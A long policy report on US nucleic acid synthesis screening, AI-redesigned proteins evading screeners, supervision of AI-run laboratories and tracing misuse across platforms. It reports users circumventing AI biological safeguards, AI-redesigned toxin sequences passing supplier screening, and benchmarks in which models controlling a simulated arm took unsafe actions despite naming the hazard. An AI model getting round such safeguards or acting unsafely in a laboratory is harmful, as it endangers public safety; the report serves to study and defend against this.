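Until now, American suppliers have largely decided for themselves how to screen orders. The 2024 Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that met its standards, but suppliers could qualify by attesting that they met them. Suppliers could also choose their own screening software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

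The framework barely took effect. Its first stage was due on April 26, 2025, and nine days later President Trump's executive order on biological research called for revising or replacing it within 90 days. The replacement took 18 months, and in the meantime it was unclear whether anyone would enforce the old rules.

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening came out on November 5, 2026. Its main innovation is outside verification of screeners, the services that compare orders with sequences of concern. NIST will set standards for screeners and test whether they meet them. It will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them. A supplier that uses a verified screener and meets the policy's other conditions counts as an Adherent Supplier. The health and agriculture departments will keep a public list of these suppliers, according to CITI Program's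 *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a supplier complies | Its own attestation | A place on the government's list |
| Screening software | Any the supplier chooses | Only screeners that NIST has verified |
| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
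| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners report flagged orders directly, and suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve |
| Machines that make DNA in the laboratory | Makers check buyers and track the machines | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |

Nucleotides are the chemical letters of DNA and RNA. A typical enzyme gene has about 1,000 of them, so a screening threshold of 50 covers every gene that Project A would order. Cerles and colleagues discussed the threshold with eight specialists, who agreed that suppliers should screen everything of 50 nucleotides or more. Screening software makes more mistakes with shorter pieces, and a lower threshold would also begin to cover the huge trade in primers, the short pieces that laboratories use to copy and detect DNA. One supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, ships about 90,000 short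 custom pieces a day.

Adherent Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep screening records for at least eight years, long enough for an investigator to look up an order after the student who placed it has graduated. NIST is to conduct adversarial tests of both screeners and suppliers, so a supplier with good screening software could still fail if it ignores the software's warnings.

Buyers face penalties similar to those in the July 2026 policy, including possible liability under the False Claims Act, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A university's simplest safeguard is to block unlisted suppliers in its purchasing system.

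The requirements take effect in phases over 340 days, ending in October 2027. Project A's team can use that time to ask whether its usual supplier intends to qualify. Any partner that receives part of the grant must follow the same purchasing rule.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA inside the laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. These machines suit AI-directed research because a robot can test a model's proposed sequence by the next morning, without waiting for a delivery. If nobody approves each design, the screener's authorisation may be the only check before the machine makes the DNA.

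NTI considers the rule on refusing unauthorised jobs one of the new policy's main strengths. The policy allows limited use without an internet connection, under conditions that NIST must verify. Baum and colleagues report that a benchtop machine can run their software on a $50 computer, so the computing need not be expensive. Preventing an owner from bypassing the check is harder, because it requires tamper-resistant hardware.

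The rule applies only to new machines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who points out that many older machines remain in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back, but doesn't require them to.

The 2024 framework's partial answer was that manufacturers should sell the special chemicals for their machines only to legitimate users, even if nobody had checked who first bought the machine, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains. This works only as long as an old machine depends on its maker's supplies. A university can also list the synthesizers it owns and replace those that cannot screen, starting with any connected to a robot.

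### AI-redesigned proteins and the repair

Suppliers' databases cover known pathogens and toxins, but AI design tools can propose proteins that nobody has catalogued. In 2023, before a workshop on AI safety, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the protein designer David Baker used AI to redesign a known toxin on a computer and sent the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies. Virtually all of the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A National Security Council official who read their paper at the workshop suggested that they not distribute it.

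A larger group, which included screening companies and DNA suppliers, then tested four screening tools more systematically. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reported that the tools could not reliably detect AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. The group developed updates that greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, the project took ten months, and the updates went to DNA synthesis companies worldwide before publication.

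The study took place entirely on computers, so it did not show that any of the redesigned toxins would have been toxic. A later laboratory study tested this with harmless proteins and suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and gets past the updated software.

The same group returned to the subject in July 2026 with *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). They cut 5,505 sequences of concern, most of them AI-redesigned, into about 700,000 fragments and ran them through the four updated tools, then did the same with 1,036 harmless sequences. Two of the tools reliably recognised the dangerous sequences from fragments as short as 50 nucleotides. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

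On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 at 50 nucleotides. NIST therefore has to set a pass mark, and a low one would treat the weakest tool as equal to the best. At least three of the four tools had already caught each redesigned sequence in the test at full length, so the study measures whether shorter pieces are harder to detect, not how well the tools would detect designs from a better AI model. Many of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, although the group has published unflattering results about its own products.

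### Screening by function

A longer-term solution is to predict what a sequence would do, whether or not it resembles anything on a list. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that proteins must obey physical and chemical constraints to work. A model might learn those constraints and recognise a harmful function in an unfamiliar protein. The article recommends starting with toxins, the easiest case, and moving later to the more complicated ways pathogens cause disease.

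Wittmann and colleagues found in 2026 that no screener based on predicted function was ready for use with real orders. They do not know whether 50 nucleotides alone contain enough information to predict function, and they expect screeners will also need information about the rest of the order and the customer.

For now, screening relies mostly on comparison with known sequences, which works well for ordinary cases. Cerles and colleagues cite a comparison of six leading tools in which most detected more than 95% of the sequences they should have and classified more than 97% correctly overall. Even with this accuracy, suppliers face a difficult problem because illegitimate orders are so rare.

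### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose that suppliers receive a million orders, ten of them illegitimate, and that screening catches 95% of the illegitimate orders and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- Illegitimate orders flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Legitimate orders flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 = about 10,000
- Chance that a flagged order is illegitimate: 9.5 ÷ 10,009.5, or about one in 1,050

A reviewer who spent half an hour on each flag would need about 5,000 hours, or 125 working weeks, to find nine or ten bad orders. The reviewer would also get used to approving flags, since more than 99.9% of them would be harmless.

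If the software caught all ten illegitimate orders, the odds that a flagged order is illegitimate would improve only to about one in 1,000. Reducing the share of legitimate orders flagged from 1% to 0.1% would improve the odds to about one in 106 and cut the review work by nine tenths. A supplier choosing between two screeners should therefore compare their false alarm rates as well as their detection rates.

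Real orders can produce far fewer flags than this example assumes. Baum and colleagues ran SecureDNA on more than 150,000 sequences that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. The software found no match for 96% of them. It matched 0.85% to a controlled organism or a virus that infects people, and it would have refused 0.27% unless the customer proved authorisation. Thirty sequences, or 0.019%, were false alarms, all from relatives of controlled viruses that were missing from the public database.

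The developers tested their own system, and the sample included no known attackers. The figures are therefore good evidence of the burden on honest customers but weak evidence of how well the system would stop someone determined to avoid it.

### What customer checks add

At SecureDNA's measured rates, screening a million sequences would lead to about 2,720 refusals, of which only 190 would be false matches. The other 2,530 would be correct matches, almost all presumably from laboratories entitled to work with those sequences, such as a team developing an influenza vaccine. Even perfect sequence-matching software could not distinguish that team from an impostor who ordered the same gene, because that requires information about the customer.

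Suppose a customer check on the 10,000 flags in the earlier example clears 99% of the legitimate customers and wrongly clears one in ten of the illegitimate ones. About 100 legitimate orders and 8.6 illegitimate ones would remain, which is few enough for a person to investigate properly. Roughly one in 13 of the remaining flags would be real.

Customer checks have traditionally been slow because suppliers sometimes have to ask the customer's institution what it has approved. SecureDNA instead lets a biosafety officer approve a laboratory in advance for particular organisms or genes. The laboratory's members confirm their identity with a physical security key or an authentication app. The system then lets matching orders through if they are going to the laboratory's registered address, and notifies the lead scientist, the biosafety officer and the institution's lawyers. Baum and colleagues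 expect about 50 legitimate requests for authorisation a day worldwide, compared with about four mistaken refusals.

Such permissions are only as reliable as the officer who grants them. They also do little to stop an insider, who would pass the identity check and have a plausible reason for the order. The notifications matter more than the check against insiders, provided someone reads them.

Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who helped develop SecureDNA, expects the new federal policy to greatly increase biosafety officers' workload. A university could reduce the extra work by reusing approvals it already holds. For example, the team behind the crop-pathogen version of Project A would have had to describe its organism and genes to a review committee before starting, and the officer could base the permission on that file.

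### What the new policy leaves open

Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, and Esvelt also welcomes the policy, but both see gaps in it.

The most obvious gap is the exemption for privately funded buyers. Cerles and colleagues cite an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will screen every customer once they have systems for screening the federally funded ones. American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, so many foreign suppliers will want to qualify to sell to those with federal funding. A small supplier with only private customers has little incentive to do so, and someone avoiding scrutiny would look for such a supplier.

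Funding is also uncertain. NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy notes that NIST has a lot to do in a short time. It can build on *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, in which Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues used the institute's data to compare screening tools. The software is cheap to run. Baum and colleagues put the cost of hosting SecureDNA's servers at $15,000 to $30,000 a year.

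The main expense is the expert staff who must keep the list up to date, test the screeners and investigate failures. If NIST verifies no screeners in time, no supplier can qualify, and the government will have to postpone the purchasing rule or stop grant holders from buying DNA. It could avoid that choice by provisionally accepting screeners that did well in existing comparisons.

Screening also costs suppliers about $15 an order, according to Cerles and colleagues, and that figure has hardly changed while DNA has become much cheaper. It adds 1% to the price of a $1,500 order but 50% to the price of a $30 order. A company that skips screening can therefore undercut one that does it, which is an argument for making every supplier screen.

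Gronvall's broader objection is that people can obtain or modify dangerous material without ordering synthetic DNA. She would put more money into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks. Her objection is a good reason not to rely on screening alone, but screening is still worth doing because the other routes generally require materials or skills that many people lack. Some of those routes could also have checks. The specialists whom Cerles and colleagues consulted generally supported checking customers who request sequences of dangerous viruses from existing collections, but they wanted a careful study of the effects first, because scientists share such material routinely and informally.

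Esvelt also thinks that a 50-nucleotide threshold leaves too much unscreened, particularly if a customer uses several suppliers. A lower threshold would bring back false alarms. Addressing his concern about multiple suppliers would require combining their records, which no single screener can do.

### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

A future administration could revise or withdraw the policy, as happened to the 2024 framework. A statute would be harder to undo and could cover private buyers. Two bipartisan bills would do this. S. 3741, introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar in January 2026, would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. H.R. 10197 followed on August 31 and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according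 to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants their sponsors to agree on a single version for the next Congress. That version would require the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and would require NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

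Unusually, the industry supports legislation. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed June's open letter on mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones and may benefit from rules that keep competitors out. Free or cheap verified screeners would reduce that risk.

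Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would go further than the American policy, because it would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, whoever the customer is. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027. China has no national screening rule, though major suppliers such as BGI belong to the IGSC and attest that they screen.

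These measures fall far short of the goals some biosecurity organisations have set. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. The starting point for the first goal is about 15% of suppliers, so it is unlikely to be met without laws in several large markets.

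### Checks inside the design tool

Screening can also happen earlier, when the AI tool produces the design. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes tools that refuse certain requests, filter their output, or log who designed what. Project A's tool could compare each proposed enzyme with a list of dangerous proteins and withhold any match before it reached a scientist or a robot. The November 2026 policy doesn't require this.

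There is little evidence that the checks built into AI tools are reliable. Few biological AI tools have any, and people get around the ones in hosted general-purpose models. The Congressional Research Service cites a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described users who had circumvented its biological safeguards. They were working scientists, and the company did not claim that they meant harm. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a general way past ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Neither example provides a failure rate, so a supplier should not relax its own screening because a customer's design came from a tool with built-in checks.

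A second check is most useful if it catches dangerous designs that the first one misses. Suppose the tool's check misses 30% of dangerous designs and the supplier's misses 5%. If the misses are unrelated, 1.5% of dangerous designs get past both. But if both checks use the same list, and the tool's check misses every dangerous design that the supplier's misses, 5% get past both, the same as with the supplier's check alone.

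Each check should therefore use the information available to it. The tool is the better place to predict function because it has the complete protein and the user's request. The supplier knows who is buying and where the DNA will go. Baum and colleagues suggest connecting the two checks by having hosted tools log the worrying designs they produce, so that suppliers' screeners can recognise those designs if somebody orders them. Project A's tool will run on the Platform, so the operator could keep that log alongside the record of who used the tool.

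## Supervising laboratories where AI chooses the experiments

Once the DNA for Project A arrives, the work moves to a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. The cycle has four steps.

1. A model proposes an experiment, such as testing a batch of new enzymes at three temperatures.
2. Software turns the proposal into instructions for each machine, down to the volume of every liquid.
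3. Robots carry out the instructions.
4. Instruments measure the outcome, and the model uses the data to make its next proposal.

General-purpose AI can now do much of the second step too. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing code for liquid-handling robots, and every agent did better than the median expert. A real robot running scripts from o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model released in 2025, assembled DNA correctly.

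Laboratories differ in how much of the cycle they automate. Berkeley Lab's A-Lab automates the whole cycle for inorganic powders. In 2023 its developers reported making two or three target compounds a day over 17 days of continuous operation, although other chemists disputed how many were new. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State has a new robotic system for experiments on microbes that live without oxygen. AIP, a federation of physics societies, reported its commissioning in late 2025 and described it as "autonomous-capable", which doesn't indicate how often scientists let it choose the experiments.

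*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail an experiment at the University of Toronto in which an AI agent studied 28 small reactions, most of them attempts to make a dye. Chemists reviewed the plan and people prepared the samples. The agent then chose the order in which to measure them, interpreted the results and picked out failed samples. During the longest stretch without a message from a researcher, almost eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

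### One approval, thousands of experiments

Review committees work much more slowly than AI systems that choose experiments. Under the July 2026 policy, an institutional review entity checks a high-risk project at least once a year. A system that proposes 500 experiments a day would propose 182,500 between annual checks. The policy also requires investigators to evaluate their work continuously, but reading one day's 500 proposals at 15 minutes each would take 125 hours.

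A committee can deal with this by approving a range of experiments in advance. Software lets proposals inside the range go ahead and holds the rest for a person to review. For Project A, the range would be the written limits in the lead scientist's application, rewritten as rules that a computer can check.

| | Runs automatically | Waits for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Organism | The approved strain of soil bacterium | Any other strain or species |
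| Design | Changes to the approved enzyme family | Any other protein |
| Reagents | Items on the project's list | Anything else |
| Operations | Growing the bacterium and measuring enzymes | Any new type of test |
| Results | Growth and enzyme activity within expected limits | Survival of a treatment that normally kills the strain |

The last row matters because a routine experiment can have a worrying result. If the bacterium survived an antibiotic that should have killed it, the software would hold the next batch and alert a scientist. The alert's timestamp would also help the team meet the policy's 24-hour reporting requirement.

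Project B's range would list permitted metals and furnace temperatures. If an alloy's predicted strength came close to an export-control threshold, the project's managers could also hold it for a specialist to see before the team shared the result.

### How well AI agents recognise hazards

An approved range would matter less if AI agents reliably noticed danger themselves. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether they do by giving six current models ordinary instructions that would cause harm if followed. Six of the eleven tasks took place in a laboratory. In one, the model had to prepare a solution from a bottle of bleach and a bottle of hydrochloric acid. In another, it had to put away everything that needed to stay cold, but one item was a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge was only for reagents. The model either answered questions about what a robot should do or controlled one itself, through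 a simulated arm in the most realistic version.

On the laboratory tasks, the models chose the unsafe action in 14% of trials when they answered a chat question and in 42% when they controlled the simulated arm. According to Alt's counts, models controlling the arm acted unsafely in 55% of trials on the four tasks involving bacteria and 18% on the two involving only chemicals. Six tasks are too few to establish that biology is harder for AI, but the difference is a reason to test a model on the kind of work it will do.

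The increase came from the three models with downloadable weights. Across all eleven tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 2% of chat trials and 80% of trials with the simulated arm. The two OpenAI models stayed at or below 10% in every version, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31%. This difference matters for the national laboratories, which are likely to rely heavily on open models. A laboratory that chose DeepSeek's model for its chat results would have greatly underestimated how often it acted unsafely with the arm.

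In 73% of the unsafe trials, the model had identified the hazard before it acted. A laboratory could therefore have separate software pause the robot whenever the model's output mentions a hazard. Some pauses would be unnecessary, and the safest models in the test were already sometimes too cautious about harmless tasks.

The test is limited evidence about real laboratories. The arm was simulated, the models ran at a low reasoning setting, and the Toronto agent chose from a short menu of approved operations instead of controlling an arm. None of the instructions were malicious, so the results concern accidents and reveal little about how a model would respond to someone who wanted to cause harm.

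Multiple-choice tests can overstate how well a model handles laboratory hazards, even when no robot is involved. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) includes 164 tasks built from camera images of laboratory benches, sinks and fume hoods. GPT-5.2, one of the stronger models at the time, scored 76.4% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 92.0% for people. When it had to find the hazards and plan a safe response without a list of answers, it scored 53.7%, against 87.3% for people. Newer models may do better, but a manager should still ask which kind of test produced a safety score.

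*Safe-SDL* (2026) uses earlier results of this kind to argue that safety must come from the design of the laboratory, because models cannot yet supervise themselves. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) objects that tests of an AI working alone overlook its value as a second check on people, who get tired and miss things. An imperfect model can still make a laboratory safer if it catches what they miss. Both arguments are consistent with a rule that the AI may stop any experiment but may not authorise one outside the approved range.

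### Controls outside the model

A laboratory has six main ways to enforce its limits.

| Control | What speaks for it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list of organisms, reagents and operations | Software can check every proposal at once | Two approved items that are dangerous together |
| Limits set in the instruments | They still work if the planning software fails | The wrong substance in a correctly handled tube |
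| Human approval outside the range | A specialist can judge a case that no rule anticipated | Risky proposals that software treats as routine |
| Limited permissions for AI agents | One agent's mistake affects less of the laboratory | Harmful use of the permissions it has |
| Stop button | It works whatever the cause of the problem | Problems that nobody notices |
| Separate storage of hazardous supplies | A robot cannot use what it cannot reach | Hazards that arise from ordinary supplies |

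The Toronto laboratory used several of these together. Before the agent started, a researcher approved its goal, measurement method, samples and maximum number of measurements. The agent could then submit requests but not send commands directly to the instrument. Software checked each request on the laboratory's server and again on the instrument's computer.

The checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 calls to its software tools. No request used an unapproved method or exceeded the limit on measurements. Most of the refusals were for practical reasons, such as duplicate requests or a busy instrument. One stopped the agent from running a sample before the researcher had given permission. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such checks can run without disrupting the work, but little evidence that they would stop a dangerous experiment. Liu and colleagues also note that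 their checks do not screen proposed experiments for chemical hazards.

The approval process had a gap unrelated to the agent. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the maximum from 20 measurements to 30. The system had no official way to amend an approved plan, so the new maximum went straight into the database without a new approval. The change was harmless, but someone could add an organism or a reagent the same way. A laboratory needs a quick way to make small amendments, and should require a second person to approve any that widen the limits.

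The survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) offers a way to decide how much freedom each agent should have. The risk depends on what the agent is authorized to do, whether people can reverse its actions, which substances and equipment it can affect, and how serious a mistake would be. An agent that decides which finished sample to measure next needs little supervision, while one that orders DNA or controls a furnace needs much more. No agent in Project A should be able to edit the approved range or release a proposal that the software has held.

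The Toronto team never tested its stop button, which blocks new requests until a person releases it. Blocking requests does not determine what should happen to a reaction already under way, and cutting the power might make things worse if it also stopped a cooling system. Each machine needs a safe state to return to, and staff should rehearse the stop procedure, including at night.

Separate storage is the simplest control and one of the most dependable, because it does not rely on software. Project A does not need pathogens or highly toxic chemicals, so the laboratory can keep them in another locked room and have a person load anything unusual. A laboratory that uses such materials every day would find this much less convenient and would have to rely more on the other controls.

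### How much time human approval takes

Suppose Project A's system makes 500 proposals a day and 2% of them fall outside the approved range. If a specialist needs 15 minutes to review each of those 10 proposals, the reviews will take two and a half hours a day.

| Share outside the range | Reviews per day | Specialist time per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 25 | 6.25 hours |
| 10% | 50 | 12.5 hours |

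At 10%, 50 proposals would need review each day. One specialist working eight hours a day could review 32 of them, leaving 18 unread. After five days, 90 would be waiting, and if the robots also ran through the weekend, the queue would reach 190 by Monday. A specialist who still had only two and a half hours a day could get through all 50 by spending three minutes on each, but that would defeat the purpose of the review.

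The safest way to handle a backlog is to treat an unanswered proposal as refused. The robots can continue with the 450 proposals a day that fall inside the approved range, so the project slows but doesn't stop. The specialist can also review similar proposals as a group. If most of them are the same harmless variation, the committee can add it to the range.

A rise from 2% to 10% may also mean that the model has moved away from the project the committee approved, in which case the project should go back for review. The specialist should also check some proposals inside the range, in case it is too broad. A random 1% would add about five reviews a day, or 75 minutes of work.

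AI might reduce the workload by reading proposals first. *ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers that could approve a plan for making a chemical, reject it or refer it to a person. The 102 test cases were three versions each of 34 plans drawn from published procedures. The versions differed in one laboratory record, which confirmed a necessary condition, left it uncertain or contradicted it.

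The best system averaged 71% accuracy across the three kinds of case, compared with 59% for a single model. It never rejected a plan that it should have approved or referred. But it approved a plan whose records omitted the concentration of a key ingredient, so nobody could tell whether the reaction would work as intended. For now, AI is better suited to rejecting flawed proposals and sorting the queue than to giving final approval.

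The same study found a fault in how another system combined the opinions of several AI specialists. The software discarded warnings it could not link to a particular record, and if no warnings remained, it approved the plan. In one case, this turned a rejection into an approval. Any laboratory that combines several checks should treat a missing or unreadable answer as a refusal. The study examined whether a laboratory was ready to carry out a plan safely, so it does not show whether AI reviewers could recognise deliberate misuse.

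### Remote users and cloud laboratories

A cloud laboratory runs experiments for people who send instructions over the internet. This gives a small college access to equipment it could not afford, but the person who designs an experiment may never meet the people responsible for the robots.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at American universities, is building a national network of laboratories where AI chooses the experiments. In its call for proposals, *Test Bed* (2025), NSF expected to make four to six awards worth about $100 million in total. It later announced that it had committed $380 million to 20 teams in fields from biology to metals.

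The call required each applicant to explain how it would vet users and their experiments, control access and deal with security risks. The laboratories that run the network must also monitor use and produce detailed reports of each experiment. But NSF left the details to the applicants, so one laboratory could accept an experiment that another had refused. The laboratories have up to two years to prepare for users from outside the original projects, so they have time to agree on minimum standards.

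The call's biosecurity requirement also needs updating, because it requires laboratories to follow the government's earlier dual-use policy, which the July 2026 policy has replaced. Under the new policy, it is unclear whether an outside customer's experiment run on a university's robots counts as the university's own research. NSF could settle this by stating in its award terms who must review such an experiment before it runs.

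Commercial cloud laboratories have fewer federal duties. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has no overarching biosafety law with enforceable penalties, apart from the rules on listed pathogens and toxins. A company that takes no federal research money can therefore largely set its own conditions for customers. A scientist with a federal grant remains responsible for her project when she sends part of it to such a company. Her funding agency could require her to choose a company that enforces her approved range and lets her stop the work.

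### The Genesis review of robotic laboratories

The White House order that launched the Genesis Mission gave the Secretary of Energy until July 22, 2026, to review federal robotic laboratories that can run AI-directed experiments. The review was to cover both the equipment and the "technical and operational standards needed", so it could have become the basis for common supervision rules. No published version was apparent in late November, but the order does not require publication, so the department may have completed the review without releasing it.

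Construction is going ahead in the meantime. In July the White House announced that four agencies would build autonomous laboratories that scientists can "run and replicate from anywhere in the country". Officials did not mention the review in that announcement or explain how anyone would supervise remote users.

Some of the missing standards may come from four robotics projects that the Department of Energy selected in October. *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026) says the department expects the projects to produce safety practices and records of how each result came about, which other laboratories can reuse. Brookhaven National Laboratory will stress-test robotic systems and compile a "verified failure atlas". Oak Ridge will develop standard descriptions of what connected machines and AI agents can do, which might make it easier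 to enforce the same approved range in different laboratories. Argonne will test whether robots that learn from experience can transfer their skills safely to new equipment, and SLAC in California will test autonomous systems at large X-ray and electron facilities.

These are research projects, and they do not yet set binding rules for any operating laboratory. The department could start sooner by requiring its robotic laboratories to report unsafe incidents, blocked requests and human interventions, as *Molecular LLM Agents* proposes. Those figures would show which laboratories send human reviewers more proposals than they could properly check.

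## Tracing misuse across shared platforms

A robotic laboratory's log covers only the last stage of a project. Before Project A's DNA reaches the robots, the team may have used a public protein database, a university's model, a commercial AI assistant, a federal computer and a DNA supplier. The organisations that provide these services each keep their own record of the team's work and seldom see the others' records.

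Tracing means connecting such records to find out who did what. It can stop misuse under way or identify its source afterwards, and fear of discovery may deter some people. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution, or establishing who caused a biological incident, as a form of deterrence. June's open letter on DNA screening, published in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), makes a similar case for keeping records of orders, so that investigators can trace a threat to its source even if no single order looked worrying.

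| Who holds the record | What it contains | How long it lasts | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public database | Downloads, perhaps with an account name | The archive decides | Archive staff |
| University that built the model | Requests for the weights and stated purposes | The university decides, subject to its grant terms | The developers |
| Commercial AI assistant | Questions, answers and payment details | Depends on the contract, and the company may store no content | The company |
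| Federal computer | Log-ins, files and computing jobs | Depends on the type of federal record | The operator and its agency |
| DNA supplier | Customer, address, sequence and screening result | At least eight years for an Adherent Supplier | The supplier, plus federal authorities if an order is suspicious |
| Remote laboratory | Instructions, robot logs and results | Depends on the contract or award | The laboratory and its customer |

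Retention periods matter because investigations often start late. Three years after an incident, an Adherent Supplier would still have the order on file, while the AI company might have deleted the conversation that led to it.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that testing an AI agent and a biological tool separately can miss what the two do together. Separate logs can miss this too. The agent's log may contain a vague question and the tool's log an unexplained design, and a reviewer would need both logs to tell that the two entries are connected.

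### What separate records miss

Suppose a misuser works on four platforms, each with a 20% chance of flagging them, and an investigator opens a case only when a person has two flags. If each platform raises at most one flag per person and doesn't share it, no investigator will ever open a case. If the platforms pool their flags, an investigator can open a case once any two platforms have flagged the person.

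- Chance of no flags: 0.8⁴ = 41%
- Chance of exactly one flag: 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³ = 41%
- Chance of two or more: the remaining 18%

If each of the four platforms wrongly flags 2% of innocent users, the chance that an innocent user is flagged by at least two is 1 − 0.98⁴ − 4 × 0.02 × 0.98³, or 0.23%. Pooling the flags would therefore implicate about 23 of 10,000 innocent users. If there were also ten misusers, the investigator would find about two of them, so only about one in 14 of the people implicated would be a misuser.

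Opening a case on a single flag would catch 59% of misusers but implicate 776 innocent people. The two-flag rule implicates far fewer innocent people, but it works only if the investigator can tell that four accounts belong to one person. If the investigator links only three of them, the chance of catching a misuser falls from 18% to 10%, and with two it falls to 4%.

The calculation also assumes that false flags are independent, which makes pooling look more accurate than it is. A virologist may be flagged on every platform for the same innocent reason. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 innocent users are virologists, and each platform has a 50% chance of flagging each one, while the average false-flag rate across all users stays at 2%. Pooling would then implicate about 82 innocent people, 69 of them virologists. A manager who pools flags should check whether they all stem from the person's field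 before treating them as separate evidence.

### From a signal to a referral

Suppose the Platform's software flags a Project A account because someone has asked the enzyme tool to redesign proteins unrelated to crop waste. The operator learns of this only because the tool runs on the Platform. If the same person had used a downloaded copy, the first sign might have been an order to a DNA supplier, which would see the sequence but not who designed it or with which tool.

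The operator then has to find the person behind the account. Colleagues sometimes share a login to save time, so the log can only narrow the search to a group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more extreme case in which one account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* that safeguards in biological tools do not reliably keep AI agents out, so a log may also attribute an agent's action to a person.

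Logs can be deleted while people are still discussing them, so the operator should copy its own immediately and ask the other organisations to stop deleting theirs, although they may decline. Under the Stored Communications Act, an American government agency can require a communications or remote computing provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while it seeks a court order. This cannot recover records the company never stored. European data protection law, however, allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as they need it.

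Linking the account to activity elsewhere is usually the hardest part of tracing misuse. Privacy law or a contract may stop the AI company from telling the Platform what the same person asked its assistant. The DNA supplier may have promised to protect the customer's sequences as trade secrets. If part of the work is classified, an official who can see the connection may be unable to explain it to the operator.

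Even linked records may look ordinary. Anthropic describes a buyer in Russia who used Claude to obtain goods with civilian and military uses, probably for government and defence customers. The work consisted of price requests, tender documents and supplier searches that seemed "individually mundane". Project B's team produces similar paperwork whenever it buys metal powder.

Before going further, the operator should look for an innocent explanation. In this example, a colleague was assessing the enzyme tool's risk for the funding agency, which meant testing whether it could improve unrelated proteins. Careful evaluation can leave almost the same log as misuse. The operator can check whether the test plan existed before the flag, because a plan written in advance is much better evidence than an explanation offered afterwards. The operator can also check whether the proteins are harmless and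 whether the results went where the plan said they would.

If the explanation holds, the operator closes the case and removes the flag from any pooled record. If the flag stayed, one more false alarm would be enough to put the colleague under investigation again. If the explanation does not hold, the operator reports a breach of research rules to the university and the funding agency, and a suspected crime to the FBI.

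### Five cases from Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biology that could also support weapons development. The company said it knew of no other private company that had made such evidence public before.

| Subject | What Claude's safeguards did | Possible benefit of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the grant-writing requests | Vaccines and treatments |
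| Bird flu in mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Earlier recognition of dangerous natural strains |
| Viruses related to smallpox | Allowed a complete grant application, which took about an hour | A weakened form of the virus |
| Animal venoms | Mostly allowed the work | Painkillers and antidepressants |
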